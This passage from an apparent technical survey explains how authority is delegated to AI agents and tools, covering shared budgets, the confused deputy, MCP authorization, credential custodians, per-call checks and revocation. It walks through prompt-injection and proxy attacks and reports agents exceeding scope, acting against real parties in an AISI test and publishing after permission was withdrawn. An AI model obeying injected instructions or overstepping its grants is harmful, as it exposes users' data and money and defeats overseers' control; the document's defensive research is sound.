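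The output monitor stopped every leak in these tests, but it allowed only 20% of the harmless tasks to be completed because it could not distinguish a leak from a confidential summary that the user had asked for. The tests also made leaks easy to detect, since the researchers had marked the secrets in advance, whereas a model could paraphrase a real secret and make it harder to detect.

Tran-Truong and colleagues therefore suggest using narrowing to control who may send what where, and checking content only at destinations that outsiders can see. A trusted person or rule would approve releasing particular data. That should block legitimate work far less often, though someone has to write the release rules or answer requests for approval. The researchers leave testing the combination to future work.

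### Limits that several agents share

Two sub-agents each authorized to buy one laptop can buy two in total, even if the user authorized only one. Zhou and Zhang give almost the same example.

The same applies to money. If the user's budget is B and the assistant gives n sub-agents budgets b₁ to bₙ, narrowing checks that

bᵢ ≤ B for every i

but the user wanted

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B

If an assistant passes its full budget B to each of n sub-agents, together they can spend up to n × B. Ten sub-agents with $1,500 each could spend $15,000, although none of them has more authority than the assistant.

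Telling agents how much the others have used does not reliably keep them within a shared limit. In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) proves that agents cannot enforce such a limit if each checks only its own use, then tests whether showing them the total helps. A team of three agents had a joint limit of 20 commands. Without the total, the team exceeded the limit in all five runs, using 57 to 72 commands. A live count lowered the median from 70 to 29, but four of five runs still went over. When software outside the agents refused the 21st command, every run stopped at exactly 20, and the teams made no less progress on their tasks. The samples are small and from a single model, but the difference is large.

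Such overruns also occur in practice. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases in which agents overspent, typically on calls to paid language models. Eleven entries in the catalogue involve a program that hands the same budget to several agents at once. When Khan reproduced this error, the agents overspent in all 30 runs, while three more careful versions never did. The catalogue does not show how common overruns are, because Khan searched specifically for reports of them.

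One remedy is to divide the budget into parts that add up to no more than the whole. In Heng's test, fixed shares of 14 and 6 commands also prevented every overrun. But one agent cannot use what another leaves unused. If the assistant split the $1,500 equally between two sub-agents, neither could afford the $1,420 laptop. The right to buy one laptop cannot be divided, so only one sub-agent should have it.

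Alternatively, agents can reserve money in a shared record before spending it. Any agent can then use what is left, but only if it can reach the record. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows that an agent cut off from the others can spend safely only from an amount set aside for it alone. Reserving also ties up extra money when nobody knows the price in advance. Khan's default method for model calls set aside four to six times what the calls eventually cost.

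Even a correctly divided budget can fail when a message is lost. Zhu and Wang describe a grant for two payments, divided equally between workers A and B:

1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends its payment, but the reply is lost.
3. The controlling software assumes that A has failed and returns A's right to the common budget.
4. B uses that right to make another payment.
5. A's original payment goes through.

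The workers have made three payments under a grant for two, although every division of the budget was correct. To prevent this, Zhu and Wang keep an uncertain payment charged to the budget until the service confirms what happened. If the service never does, the workflow has to write off that part of the budget. In the laptop example, the user might then have to authorise the purchase again even though the company had bought nothing.

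### Permissions that are harmless apart and harmful together

Suppose a company forbids its agents to read confidential files and then send mail outside the company. One sub-agent has the permissions {read files} and another has {send mail}. Neither set alone allows a violation, but their union does, because the second sub-agent can send out whatever the first passes to it.

This case resembles the two laptops, except that the permissions combine as a union instead of a sum. The two laptops exceed the user's grant, but the assistant may legitimately have had permission both to read files and to send mail, so the combination can lie entirely within the grant. A list of permitted actions cannot express a rule that forbids two of them together.

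Tools that can be combined in this way are easy to find. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) counted servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, and found 121 with a tool that takes in outside content, 149 with one that reads private data, and 89 with one that has network access. An agent connected to all three kinds of server could read an attacker's instruction, fetch a private file and send it out over the network.

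*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) adds a list of forbidden combinations of kinds of action to each grant. At a handover, the permissions can only shrink and the list can only grow. A monitor outside the model records which kinds of action have occurred in the session and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden pair.

Muruaga proves that this works if every harmful outcome requires both actions in at least one listed pair. The monitor records whichever action in the pair comes first and refuses the other. The monitor must also decide on one action at a time. Otherwise, it could approve one sub-agent's request to read a file at the same moment as another's request to send mail.

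The list of pairs has to be complete, which is hard to guarantee. In 544 simulated attempts to steal data, the full list stopped every attack, but 39.9% succeeded when Muruaga removed a single pair. Even with the full list, 60.4% of 510 attacks that aimed to do direct harm got through, because a single permitted action was enough. An attacker can also read a file in one session and send it in the next, since the monitor's record covers only one session.

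With the complete system, which includes other checks, agents completed 13.9 percentage points fewer tasks, or 8.6 points fewer when a simulated person could approve some of the blocked actions. Someone also has to write the list, although three to nine pairs were enough in each area tested. A careless list could easily block the laptop purchase, because the assistant must read the receipt and then send it. Muruaga lets the person who starts a session declare that the task needs both actions, but that exception removes the protection. Forbidding only mail to outside addresses would be better.

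Agents can also combine facts without sending anything. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an assistant that reads a person's calendar, location, email and contacts, and infers a relationship that it couldn't infer from any one of them. They compare this to an old database problem, where someone learns a protected fact by asking several questions that each look safe. The remedies they list include limiting the number of queries and tracking where each fact came from. Such limits would make the assistant less useful, since people use assistants partly to bring information together. They consider the problem largely unsolved.

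### Errors in the root grant

Narrowing cannot correct a mistake in the root grant. Tran-Truong and colleagues repeated their 45 attacks with the same monitor but different root grants. None succeeded with a minimal grant. When they added one external address to the grant "for convenience", 30 succeeded, and the monitor stopped only the 15 that tried to use a revoked grant.

Other mistakes blocked legitimate work or had no effect in these tests. A grant without permission to send, for example, stopped all 45 harmless tasks. People will notice a mistake like that quickly, but a grant that allows one destination too many lets every normal task succeed, so nobody has a reason to check it.

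Broad grants are often the easiest to issue. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), an agent that uses one common type of GitHub token can call about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every code repository its user can access. The paper also cites tests in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privileges than necessary in over 30% of cases.

Users also leave limits out of their requests. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied the automatic permission checkers in three coding agents. In one task, a user asked an agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposed to delete a colleague's files, and the checker approved. Overall, the checkers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex.

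Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that was in neither the user's request nor the tools' output. Stronger models did not reliably help. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the permitted scope, the checkers' approval rates for the same actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the checkers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. In 384 new runs with the scope stated, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions.

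The researchers could write those sentences because they had the benchmark's answers, but a real user would have to think of the rules themselves. Someone who asks for a laptop may not think to say it must be new until a refurbished one arrives.

A language model could write the policy instead, but it can make the same kind of omission. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested a model that translated written policies into code in a single attempt. Where a policy limited access to the owner of a record, 60% of the results left that condition out. A rule for "the assigned nurse" could become a rule for every nurse. The paper proposes breaking the translation into structured steps.

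Asking users to write general rules also has limits. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent for a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond their requests. Some approved each action separately, while others first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

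The rules reduced the number of questions from 18 to about 11, but blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than separate approval. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. A person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead under the rules, so deciding in advance helps only if people are willing to choose "never".

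An organisation can set limits on its users' behalf. Tran-Truong and colleagues want the adapter to start from a minimal template for each type of task and to require a user's confirmation or a company rule before adding any external destination. A template for buying equipment could fix the accounts address, exclude refurbished goods and allow only one purchase for the whole task. The company would have to maintain these templates, and employees with unusual requests would have to wait for an exception.

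## Passing authority to tools

Even if a careful grant limits the assistant to one laptop and one receipt address, the assistant has to call tools to charge a card or send mail, and each tool needs enough authority to do its part of the job. The danger is that a tool, or the agent calling it, will use one party's authority to do what somebody else asks.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

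*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) named this problem with a story from about eleven years earlier. Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers, kept its compiler (a program that turns source code into a runnable program) in a directory called SYSX. The compiler wrote statistics about which language features people used to a file in the same directory, so Tymshare allowed it to write to any file there. Users could also give the compiler the name of a file for debugging output.

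One user gave the compiler the name of the billing file, which was also in SYSX, as the place to write debugging output. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

Hardy explains the problems with the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse any file name in SYSX, but some users might have legitimate reasons to write there. It could refuse only the billing file, but SYSX contained other sensitive files, and the compiler would need updating whenever a new one was added. Tymshare instead added a command that let the compiler choose between its own authority and the user's. Some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and when Hardy last wrote down the rule for opening a file, it had fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

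Hardy thought the underlying fault was that the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to specify which one to use for a given file. An assistant and a payment tool can both end up in the same position.

| | Tymshare | Assistant as deputy | Payment tool as deputy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deputy's authority | write any file in SYSX | send company mail to anyone | charge any card on file |
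| Intended use | save statistics | send the receipt to accounts | charge the card assigned to the user |
| Party without that authority | a user of the compiler | a seller who writes a product page | another employee's assistant |
| What that party supplies | the billing file's name | an outside email address | the number of the director's card |
| Result | lost billing records | a stranger gets the receipt | the director's card pays |

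### What capabilities cure and what they leave

Hardy's remedy is to replace file names with capabilities. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability to the statistics file, and each user would supply a capability to the file for debugging output. A user who has no capability to the billing file cannot supply one, so the compiler does not have to decide whether that user may write to it.

This fully solves the payment tool's problem if the tool has no other access to cards. Each assistant would give the tool a reference to a restricted version of one card instead of a card number. The other employee's assistant has no reference to the director's card and cannot make one up.

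Capabilities protect the assistant only partly. A product page can contain an email address but not a capability to an inbox. If the mail tool accepts only capabilities, and the assistant has one only for the accounts inbox, a hidden instruction cannot make it send the receipt anywhere else. But if the assistant is also negotiating with a supplier and has a capability to the supplier's inbox, an instruction on the page could make it send the receipt there. The user had good reasons to grant both capabilities, but the assistant would be using the wrong one for the receipt.

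Hardy's compiler would not have made that mistake, because its programmers had fixed in code which output went to which file. A language model makes that choice again each time, based on the text it has just read. Capabilities therefore prevent a stranger from directing an agent at something outside its authority, but the stranger can still influence how the agent uses the authority it has. The assistant could still buy the worse of two laptops or put a secret in a permitted message. An operator can reduce this risk by giving the supplier negotiations to a separate agent, so that no agent has both inboxes. A component outside the model can also check each call.

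### Three ways to let a tool pay

Most arrangements for the laptop purchase use one of three designs. In the first, the payment tool receives a token for the user's or the assistant's account and uses it at the card company. In the second, the tool has a service account, a login that belongs to a program instead of a person, and uses it to make payments for all the tool's users. In the third, a custodian keeps the credential and performs only the operation that someone has approved.

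| | Tool receives a token | Tool has a service account | Custodian keeps the credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can charge the card | the tool, and anyone else with a copy of the token | the tool | the custodian |
| Whose account appears in the card company's log | the user's or the assistant's | the tool's | the user's |
| Who enforces the $1,500 limit | the card company, if the token includes the limit | the tool | the custodian |
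| Worst a compromised tool can do | anything the token allows, until it expires or someone cancels it | charge every card the account covers | propose bad purchases and lie about the results |

The damage a compromised tool can do depends on what its token allows. A token for a single charge of up to $1,500 limits the tool to one bad purchase, while the user's ordinary login would let it do almost anything the user can do with the account. Reusing the assistant's token is also impersonation, because the card company's log doesn't show that the tool was involved.

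A service account makes the tool's involvement obvious but hides the user's, unless the tool passes on the user's name and the card company records it. It also recreates the problem with Tymshare's compiler, because the tool has authority over many people's cards and has to work out from each request which one to use.

With a custodian, a compromised tool cannot make a charge that nobody approved. However, the custodian becomes the most valuable target in the system.

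### What the Model Context Protocol requires

The Model Context Protocol rules out the crudest way of handing over a token. Its current version is dated 28 July 2026. In its terms, the software that connects the assistant to tools is a client and the program that offers a tool is a server. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the two proceed roughly as follows:

1. The client contacts the payment server without a token. The server refuses and indicates which authorisation server it trusts.
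2. The client asks that authorisation server for a token and must state which payment server the token is for.
3. The user approves the request in a browser.
4. The client checks that the reply came from the authorisation server it expected, if the reply identifies its sender.
5. The client sends the token with every request, and the payment server must check that the token was meant for it.

The July version made the check in step 4 compulsory (Dissanayaka, 2026, *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*). The check prevents a dishonest authorisation server from tricking the client into sending it codes or tokens from an honest one. Tabata (2026, *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*) counts six such refinements and regards them all as clarifications of established web practice.

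If the payment server has to call the card company, it needs a separate token from the card company's authorisation server. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the payment server from passing on the token it received from the client.

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons for this ban. A client whose token also works at the card company could bypass the payment server's controls, such as a limit on the number of requests. The card company's log could show the wrong party, which would make an incident harder to investigate. Someone with a stolen token could use a poorly secured server to reach the data behind it. And if several services accept the same token, an attacker who compromises one can use the token at the others.

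The ban leaves several gaps. Authorisation is optional in the protocol. Tools that run on the user's own computer and exchange text directly with the client are supposed to take their credentials from the environment, where other programs may be able to read them. The tokens are bearer tokens, and their permissions are usually broad labels such as "files:write", which cannot express a limit such as "$1,500 at most".

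Permissions also tend to accumulate. When a token lacks a required permission, the server specifies which one is missing, and the client requests a new token that covers it and every permission requested before. An assistant that works all day could finish with much more authority than its last task needs. The user may have to approve each addition, but Dissanayaka points out that an agent can act on an approval hundreds of calls later, in ways the user didn't foresee.

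The protocol's own documentation includes a modern confused deputy. It involves a proxy, a server that connects many clients to another company's service under a single identity:

1. The user approves the proxy at the card company, which stores a cookie in the user's browser to remember this.
2. An attacker registers a program with the proxy and gives the attacker's own address for replies.
3. The attacker persuades the user to click a link that requests access for that program.
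4. The card company recognises the proxy's identity and the cookie, and skips the approval page.
5. The proxy sends a login code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token.

The user approved the proxy once, and the attacker benefits from that approval. To prevent this, the proxy must show the user which client is requesting access and get approval for each client before it contacts the card company.

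### SUDP: a custodian for one approved operation

Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, call the usual practice "authorization by exposure", in which a developer lets an agent act by giving it access to a reusable secret. A hidden instruction that briefly fools the agent can then compromise the account for months. They cite an audit of 17,022 add-on skills for agents, which found that 520 of them leaked credentials.

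Their Secret-Use Delegation Protocol (SUDP) lets the agent cause a payment without holding anything it could use to make another. For the laptop, it would work like this:

1. The assistant or its payment tool makes its usual request to the card company, with a placeholder where the credential would go.
2. The system intercepts the request and turns it into an exact description of the operation, including the amount, the expiry time and the number of uses. The custodian adds a random value that it will accept only once.
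3. The user's phone displays the description, and the user approves it with a passkey, a signing key that never leaves the device.
4. The passkey signs a fingerprint of the description and the random value. The same approval produces a key that unlocks the stored credential.
5. The custodian recalculates the fingerprint and checks the signature.
6. It unlocks the credential, makes the charge and returns only the result.

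The fingerprint in step 4 is

β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o))

where o is the description of the operation, r is the random value, H is a hash function, ‖ means joining two pieces of data, and the label keeps a signature made for this purpose from working for another. If someone changes $1,420 to $4,000 after the user has approved, H(o) changes and the signature no longer matches. If someone sends the same approval twice, the custodian rejects it because r has already been used.

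Sweeney's delegation server also keeps stored logins away from the agent, but unlike in SUDP, the agent has a reusable token. In SUDP, someone who copies the custodian's disk also can't recover the card credential, because unlocking it requires the user's passkey.

Yu and colleagues prove six of the seven security properties they define. The remaining one, secrecy from an attacker who can read the custodian's memory while it is using the credential, requires special hardware. The proofs assume that the description contains every detail that matters, that the user's screen shows all of it, and that nobody can add anything afterwards. The first assumption may be hard to meet in practice. If the description left out the delivery address, for example, the user could approve the right laptop at the right price and an attacker could have it shipped elsewhere.

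In a test, SUDP added 0.76 milliseconds to a call that took 0.45 milliseconds without it. The test used a simulated passkey and did not count the time a person needs to read and approve a request, which is probably the main overhead. A user can reduce that time by giving standing approval for frequent, low-risk operations such as reading an inbox, but a hijacked agent can then use that approval as often as its terms allow. SUDP will also carry out a bad purchase if the user approves it, and participants in Yan's experiment approved most of the excessive actions that went ahead.

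### Checking every call

A program can make some of these decisions without asking anyone. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined whether common software for building agents does this by default, covering LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's toolkit. All of them let a developer choose which tools an agent can call, but none checked by default whether the values in a particular call were authorised. An agent with a refund tool could therefore choose any amount and recipient that the tool and its key accepted.

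In a demonstration with a simulated merchant, LangChain carried out a call that redirected payouts to an attacker's account. Mellafe Zuvic's monitor, ScopeGate, blocked the same call because the account was not on a list set by the operator. ScopeGate also enforces a maximum amount and rejects calls without an idempotency key where the operator's policy requires one. It stopped all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it, although an earlier version had let one through. That attempt gave the amount as "not a number", a special value that is neither above nor below any limit, so a simple comparison did not catch it.

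A list of permitted accounts works well when the company knows in advance whom it will pay. It is less useful for a laptop from a shop that nobody has used before. Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, check where a value came from instead of comparing it with a list. Their system issues a new token for every call:

1. The agent proposes a call and states its purpose.
2. A policy engine outside the model checks that the policy allows this purpose, that the agent has taken any required earlier steps, and that the call would not complete a forbidden combination of permissions.
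3. The engine checks the origin of every sensitive value in the call.
4. If everything passes, it signs a token for that action and resource. In the example policy for bank transfers, the token lasts 30 seconds and works once.
5. A gateway checks the token and forwards the call to the tool.

The model supplies the stated purpose, so that purpose is not evidence of good intentions. The check in step 3 is more informative. The policy writer marks certain values as sensitive and certain sources as untrusted, and the engine rejects a sensitive value that appears only in untrusted sources. It would accept the accounts department's address, which was in the user's request, and reject an address that appeared only on a product page. It would also reject the seller's payment details if they appeared only on the seller's page, where a buyer would normally find them. The policy writer has to anticipate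 such cases.

Suresh and Gao tested AGENTCAP on simulated tasks with hidden instructions. They used 949 attacked cases from AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel, Slack and office work, and 1,054 from InjecAgent.

| Test and model | Successful attacks, unprotected | Successful attacks, AGENTCAP | User's task completed under attack, unprotected | User's task completed under attack, AGENTCAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
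| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 73.6% | 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 75.7% | 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 74.1% | 69.9% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 73.0% | 69.9% |

When there was no attack, AGENTCAP reduced the share of completed tasks by 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points, with the largest loss for GPT-5.4 on AgentDojo. Progent, an earlier system in which a model writes the rules for each task, stopped about as many attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo as AGENTCAP did. But agents using Progent completed only 59.6% of the attacked tasks, because its rules often did not account for legitimate values and so blocked them.

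The policies had gaps that the zeros for GPT-5.4 do not reveal. Some attacks on GPT-4o succeeded because a policy had not marked a value as sensitive or a source as untrusted, and others only aimed to change the agent's written answer, which no check on tool calls can prevent. GPT-5.4 probably didn't attempt the actions that the policies would have allowed. These gaps matter for cheaper models, which companies are likely to use for routine work. In a set of 27 models that Mellafe Zuvic cites, the low-cost ones attempted an unauthorised action in 60% of attacks on average, compared with 19% for the flagship models.

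Suresh and Gao ran each condition only once, so they cannot say how much the results would vary. They did not test the defence against attackers who adapt to it. They wrote the AgentDojo policies after reading the descriptions of the users' tasks. They did not change the policies afterwards, but a company would rarely know its employees' requests so well.

AGENTCAP lowers an agent's trust score after each refusal and, with the default settings, cuts off all of the agent's authority after three consecutive refusals. A hostile product page might therefore stop the user's purchase by provoking that many in a row.

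### Tools that change after approval

These checks depend on a tool still doing what it did when someone approved it. A supplier, or an attacker who takes over the supplier, can change the tool later. *MCP Security Best Practices*, a guide for developers, calls this a "rug pull" and recommends pinning each server to a specific version and comparing a tool's description with the old one at every update. The model reads the description, so a new version could contain a hidden instruction.

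Zhou and Zhang describe a design called ETDI in which the supplier signs a numbered definition of each tool, including the permissions it needs. To gain permission to read the user's mail, a payment tool would need a new definition, and the runtime could ask the user for approval again. But the signature does not cover the tool's program. If the payment tool runs on its supplier's computers, the supplier can change the program without changing the definition, and the user has no copy to compare.

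A tool on the user's own computer is easier to pin to one version, because the runtime can store a hash of the program and run only a program that matches it. But it can do more damage if it was malicious from the start, since it normally runs with the same privileges as the client. The Model Context Protocol requires clients that offer one-click installation to show the full command that will run and ask for approval. It also recommends running these tools in a sandbox with restricted access to files and the network.

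For a hosted tool, the user's best protection is to limit what the tool holds. If a payment tool's operator turns dishonest, they can immediately misuse a service account or a stored token. If a custodian holds the credentials instead, the operator still needs someone to approve the next charge.

### Tools that call other tools

The payment tool may call a fraud-checking service, and that service may call a credit agency. Since the payment tool cannot forward the assistant's token, each of these calls needs its own credential. The fraud-checking service can then identify the payment tool as the caller, but may not be able to identify whom the tool is acting for.

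tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026) notes that the protocol forbids forwarding but leaves it to developers to decide how a tool should show that it is acting for a particular user. An open request asks the protocol's maintainers to support token exchange for this purpose. With token exchange, the payment tool could obtain a token that identifies the user as subject and the tool as actor. Without it, developers are likely to use a service account, which brings back the confused deputy one step further along.

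A check on the assistant's call to a tool covers only that call, not any calls the tool then makes. Suppose the monitor approves a payment of $1,420, and the payment tool then sends the user's name, address and purchase history to a fraud-checking service. The monitor will not detect this transfer unless the second call also passes through it. Zhou and Zhang stress that permission at one boundary does not establish permission at the next, so access to a document does not include the right to send it to a hosted service. A tool's definition should therefore list the other services it uses and the data it sends them.

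Tools also pass identifiers to each other. A shop's search tool might create a shopping cart and return its number, which the assistant then gives to the checkout tool. Under the Model Context Protocol, a server must not treat the number as proof of who is calling, and should check that the cart belongs to the user. Like the file name at Tymshare, the number identifies a resource but gives no right to use it.

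### Stolen tokens and unsanctioned actions

In August 2025, attackers used stolen tokens from Drift, Salesloft's sales chat tool, to copy data from its customers' accounts at Salesforce, a service for managing customer records. Google's threat researchers dated the copying to 8–18 August and estimated that it could have affected more than 700 organisations. Cloudflare, one of the customers, found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen data and replaced them.

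Vercel, a company that hosts websites, disclosed a similar breach on 19 April 2026. According to Trend Micro, malware infected Context.ai, an outside supplier, in about February. The attackers used Context.ai's tokens for Google Workspace, Google's office software, to get into Vercel's internal systems, where they reached environment variables from a limited number of customer projects. Such variables often contain further credentials, as Cloudflare's customer support records did, so one stolen token can lead to many more.

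In both cases, the arrangement that failed was giving a tool a token for its customer's account. The ban on forwarding tokens would not have helped, because the tools held tokens meant for them. Key-bound tokens would have helped only if the attackers had not also obtained the keys. A custodian like SUDP's would have protected credentials that needed a fresh approval for each use. But a tool that copies customer data continuously would need a standing approval, which an attacker who controlled the tool could also use.

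An agent can also exceed its authority without anyone stealing credentials. In July 2026, AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, gave several models a cybersecurity challenge and ran it 122 times. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The challenge did not authorise the agents to act against strangers, but their internet connection made it possible. Protecting credentials does not prevent actions that need none, and SUDP deliberately allows requests that use none of the user's stored credentials. An operator therefore also has to restrict which addresses an agent can reach.

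## Withdrawing authority that has been passed on

At 14:00 the user finds a spare laptop in the office and no longer wants to buy one. By then the assistant has given a buying sub-agent the right to charge the card, and the buying sub-agent has passed that right to a checkout sub-agent. The user needs to withdraw the right from all three agents, and perhaps stop an order one of them has already sent.

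### Revocation, expiry, cancellation and reversal

Revocation withdraws authority before it would otherwise end. It is easy to confuse with three other things.

| | What happens | For the laptop | What it does not affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | authority ends at a time set in advance | the right to buy ends at 18:00 | anything done before 18:00 |
| Revocation | someone ends authority early | the user withdraws the right at 14:00 | orders the card company has already accepted |
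| Cancellation | someone asks a running task to stop | the runtime tells the checkout sub-agent to stop | the sub-agent's token, which still works |
| Reversal | a new action offsets an earlier one | the shop takes the laptop back and refunds $1,420 | what the shop has learned about the company |

A token expires at a set time, but the reason for granting it may end sooner. If the laptop arrives at 15:00, a token that expires at 18:00 still works for another three hours. Bucci, in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, calls the use of such leftover credentials "ghost execution". *Lingering Authority* (2026) addresses the same problem in coding agents by tying temporary rights to a step of the task. An agent might get access to a second file only for the step in which it changes that file. Similarly, the right to charge the card could end when the shop confirms the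 order, provided that a component outside the model determines when the order has been confirmed.

### Four ways to withdraw a right

David Redell described a method for capability systems in 1974. It puts a small object, a forwarder, between the holder and the resource:

1. The assistant has a reference to the card. It creates a forwarder that passes every request on to the card.
2. It gives the sub-agent a reference to the forwarder and keeps a switch for itself.
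3. The sub-agent sends its order to the forwarder, which passes it to the card.
4. To revoke the right, the assistant uses the switch. The forwarder drops its reference to the card, and later orders fail.

Anyone the sub-agent has passed the forwarder to loses access too. The assistant can also give two sub-agents separate forwarders and disconnect only one. Miller and colleagues used this design to answer the common claim that nobody can revoke a capability. The design works only if the sub-agent never obtains a direct reference to the card. Between companies, someone also has to keep the forwarder running as a server, much like Sweeney's delegation server.

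If tokens are short-lived, the issuer can withdraw authority by refusing to renew them. A token that lasts five minutes has to be replaced every five minutes, so the card company doesn't have to do anything new when the issuer stops supplying replacements.

The card company can instead send the token to the issuer each time an agent uses it, and the issuer looks up whether the token is still active and replies.

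Lastly, the issuer can publish a signed list of withdrawn tokens. The card company downloads the list at intervals and refuses any token on it. The issuer can delete an entry once the token expires, which keeps the list short. Asor's offline chains rely on this kind of list.

Suppose an agent makes 10 calls a minute, and the user withdraws its authority just after the agent receives a new token or the service downloads a new list.

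| Mechanism | Calls possible after withdrawal | If the issuer is unreachable |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute tokens | up to 50 | the agent can work until its token expires |
| List downloaded every minute | up to 10 | the service must trust an old list or stop |
| Check with the issuer at each use | none | work stops at once |
| Forwarder | none | work continues as long as the forwarder runs |

These figures leave out calls already in progress and assume that the issuer learns of the withdrawal immediately. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) suggests budgeting for v(T + δ) calls, where v is the rate of calls, T is the token's lifetime and δ is the delay before the issuer learns of the withdrawal. With a half-minute delay, the 50 calls become 55. One-minute tokens would reduce the original 50 to 10, but the agent would need five times as many renewals and could keep working for at most a minute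 during an outage.

An assistant that reads a shop's catalogue fifty more times after its authority is withdrawn does no harm, so five-minute tokens are good enough for reading. One more charge could buy a laptop that nobody wants, so the card company should check with the issuer before every charge, even if an outage makes the assistant miss an offer. Bucci similarly holds that a system should refuse an action when it cannot complete a check, and that exceptions such as emergency access need an explicit justification.

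### Checking at the moment of the effect

Even with an online check, the issuer can confirm a token and then record its withdrawal a tenth of a second later, too late to stop the charge. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) closes this gap by having the service confirm the approval and record the charge in one indivisible database operation, so a withdrawal cannot come between them.

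This is harder when one service keeps the approval and another makes the charge. The approval service then issues a short-lived reservation that can be used once, for one exact action. The reservation stays valid even if the user withdraws the approval, so the charge can still go through until the reservation expires.

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents would notice a withdrawal themselves. Five models carried out 18 tasks with a prompt that allowed changes only while the approval and its conditions still held. After the agent had started preparing or writing a change, the owner withdrew the approval or altered something it depended on. The table shows how many of 36 runs ended with an unauthorised change when the service did not check.

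| Model | No signal | Agent received a notice | Agent could query the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some of the requests. A notice helped every model, while the chance to ask helped mainly GPT, the only one that nearly always asked. Qwen failed in most of its unsuccessful runs with a notice because it sent the final request together with the preparation, before the notice could arrive. An operator should therefore tell agents about a withdrawal but leave enforcement to the service.

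In a separate test, agents fixed software bugs and then published the result. The owner had silently withdrawn permission to publish to the live system. When the service checked only the code, GPT, Sonnet and Fable published to the live system in all 12 runs. When the service also checked the permission, none did, and in 11 of 12 runs the agents instead published to a test system for which they had a separate grant.

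### An agent with two givers

An agent may have received the same right from more than one party. Suppose a company's buying assistant and its budget assistant both let a price checker read shop catalogues, and the price checker has started a sub-agent to read one of them.

```
            +--> buying assistant (A) --+
company ----+                           +--> price checker (C) --> catalogue reader (D)
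            +--> budget assistant (B) --+
```

The buying assistant withdraws its grant to the price checker. Under the simplest form of cascading revocation, the price checker loses the right, and so does everything below it. The budget assistant's work stops too, although nobody withdrew its grant directly.

VERA removes only the link from A to C. An agent keeps the right as long as at least one unbroken path of grants connects it to the company. The agents that lose it are

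T(e, G) = reach(G) ∖ reach(G ∖ {e})

where G is the graph, e is the withdrawn link, and reach(G) is the set of agents connected to a root. The formula takes everyone who had authority before and removes everyone who still has it afterwards. Here the two sets are the same, so nobody loses the right.

| Link withdrawn | Cascade removes the right from | VERA removes the right from |
|---|---|---|
| A to C | C and D | nobody |
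| company to A | A, C and D | A |
| A to C and B to C together | C and D | C and D |

In the last row, withdrawing either link alone affects nobody, but withdrawing both takes the right away from C and D. A program that works out each withdrawal separately and combines the answers would wrongly leave them with it. This shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of 39,991 sampled sets of withdrawals on random graphs. The program has to remove all the links first and then check which agents are still connected.

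Revocation can also stop too early. If D belonged to another company and depended only on A's grant, a cascade limited to the first company's records would not reach it. VERA uses signed grants and withdrawals, so another company can check who has lost authority without asking a central server.

Liu, Yu and Jiang tested the design on 500 runs of workflows built with LangGraph. Across 1,960 withdrawals, the cascade removed exactly the right agents in 35.7% of cases, and a cascade limited to one organisation did so in 49.0%. VERA was right every time because the paper defines the right answer by VERA's own rule. The results on how often the choice of rule matters are more informative. In 13 of the 25 combinations of workflow and input, at least one agent had received authority from more than one giver. In 18 graphs taken from other developers' open-source programs, the cascade gave a different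 answer for 54.9% of links. Those graphs show which parts of a program call which others, and may not match the grants a company would make.

A service checks the signed evidence once per withdrawal rather than at every call, and the check took about half a second for a graph of 2,000 agents. The design does not specify how quickly notice of a withdrawal spreads.

Path-based revocation suits routine changes such as the end of a project, because other departments that share the price checker will not want it to stop. But the price checker must keep a right only if a surviving path covers that same right. If the budget assistant let it read catalogues and only the buying assistant let it use the card, withdrawing the buying assistant's grant should end its use of the card.

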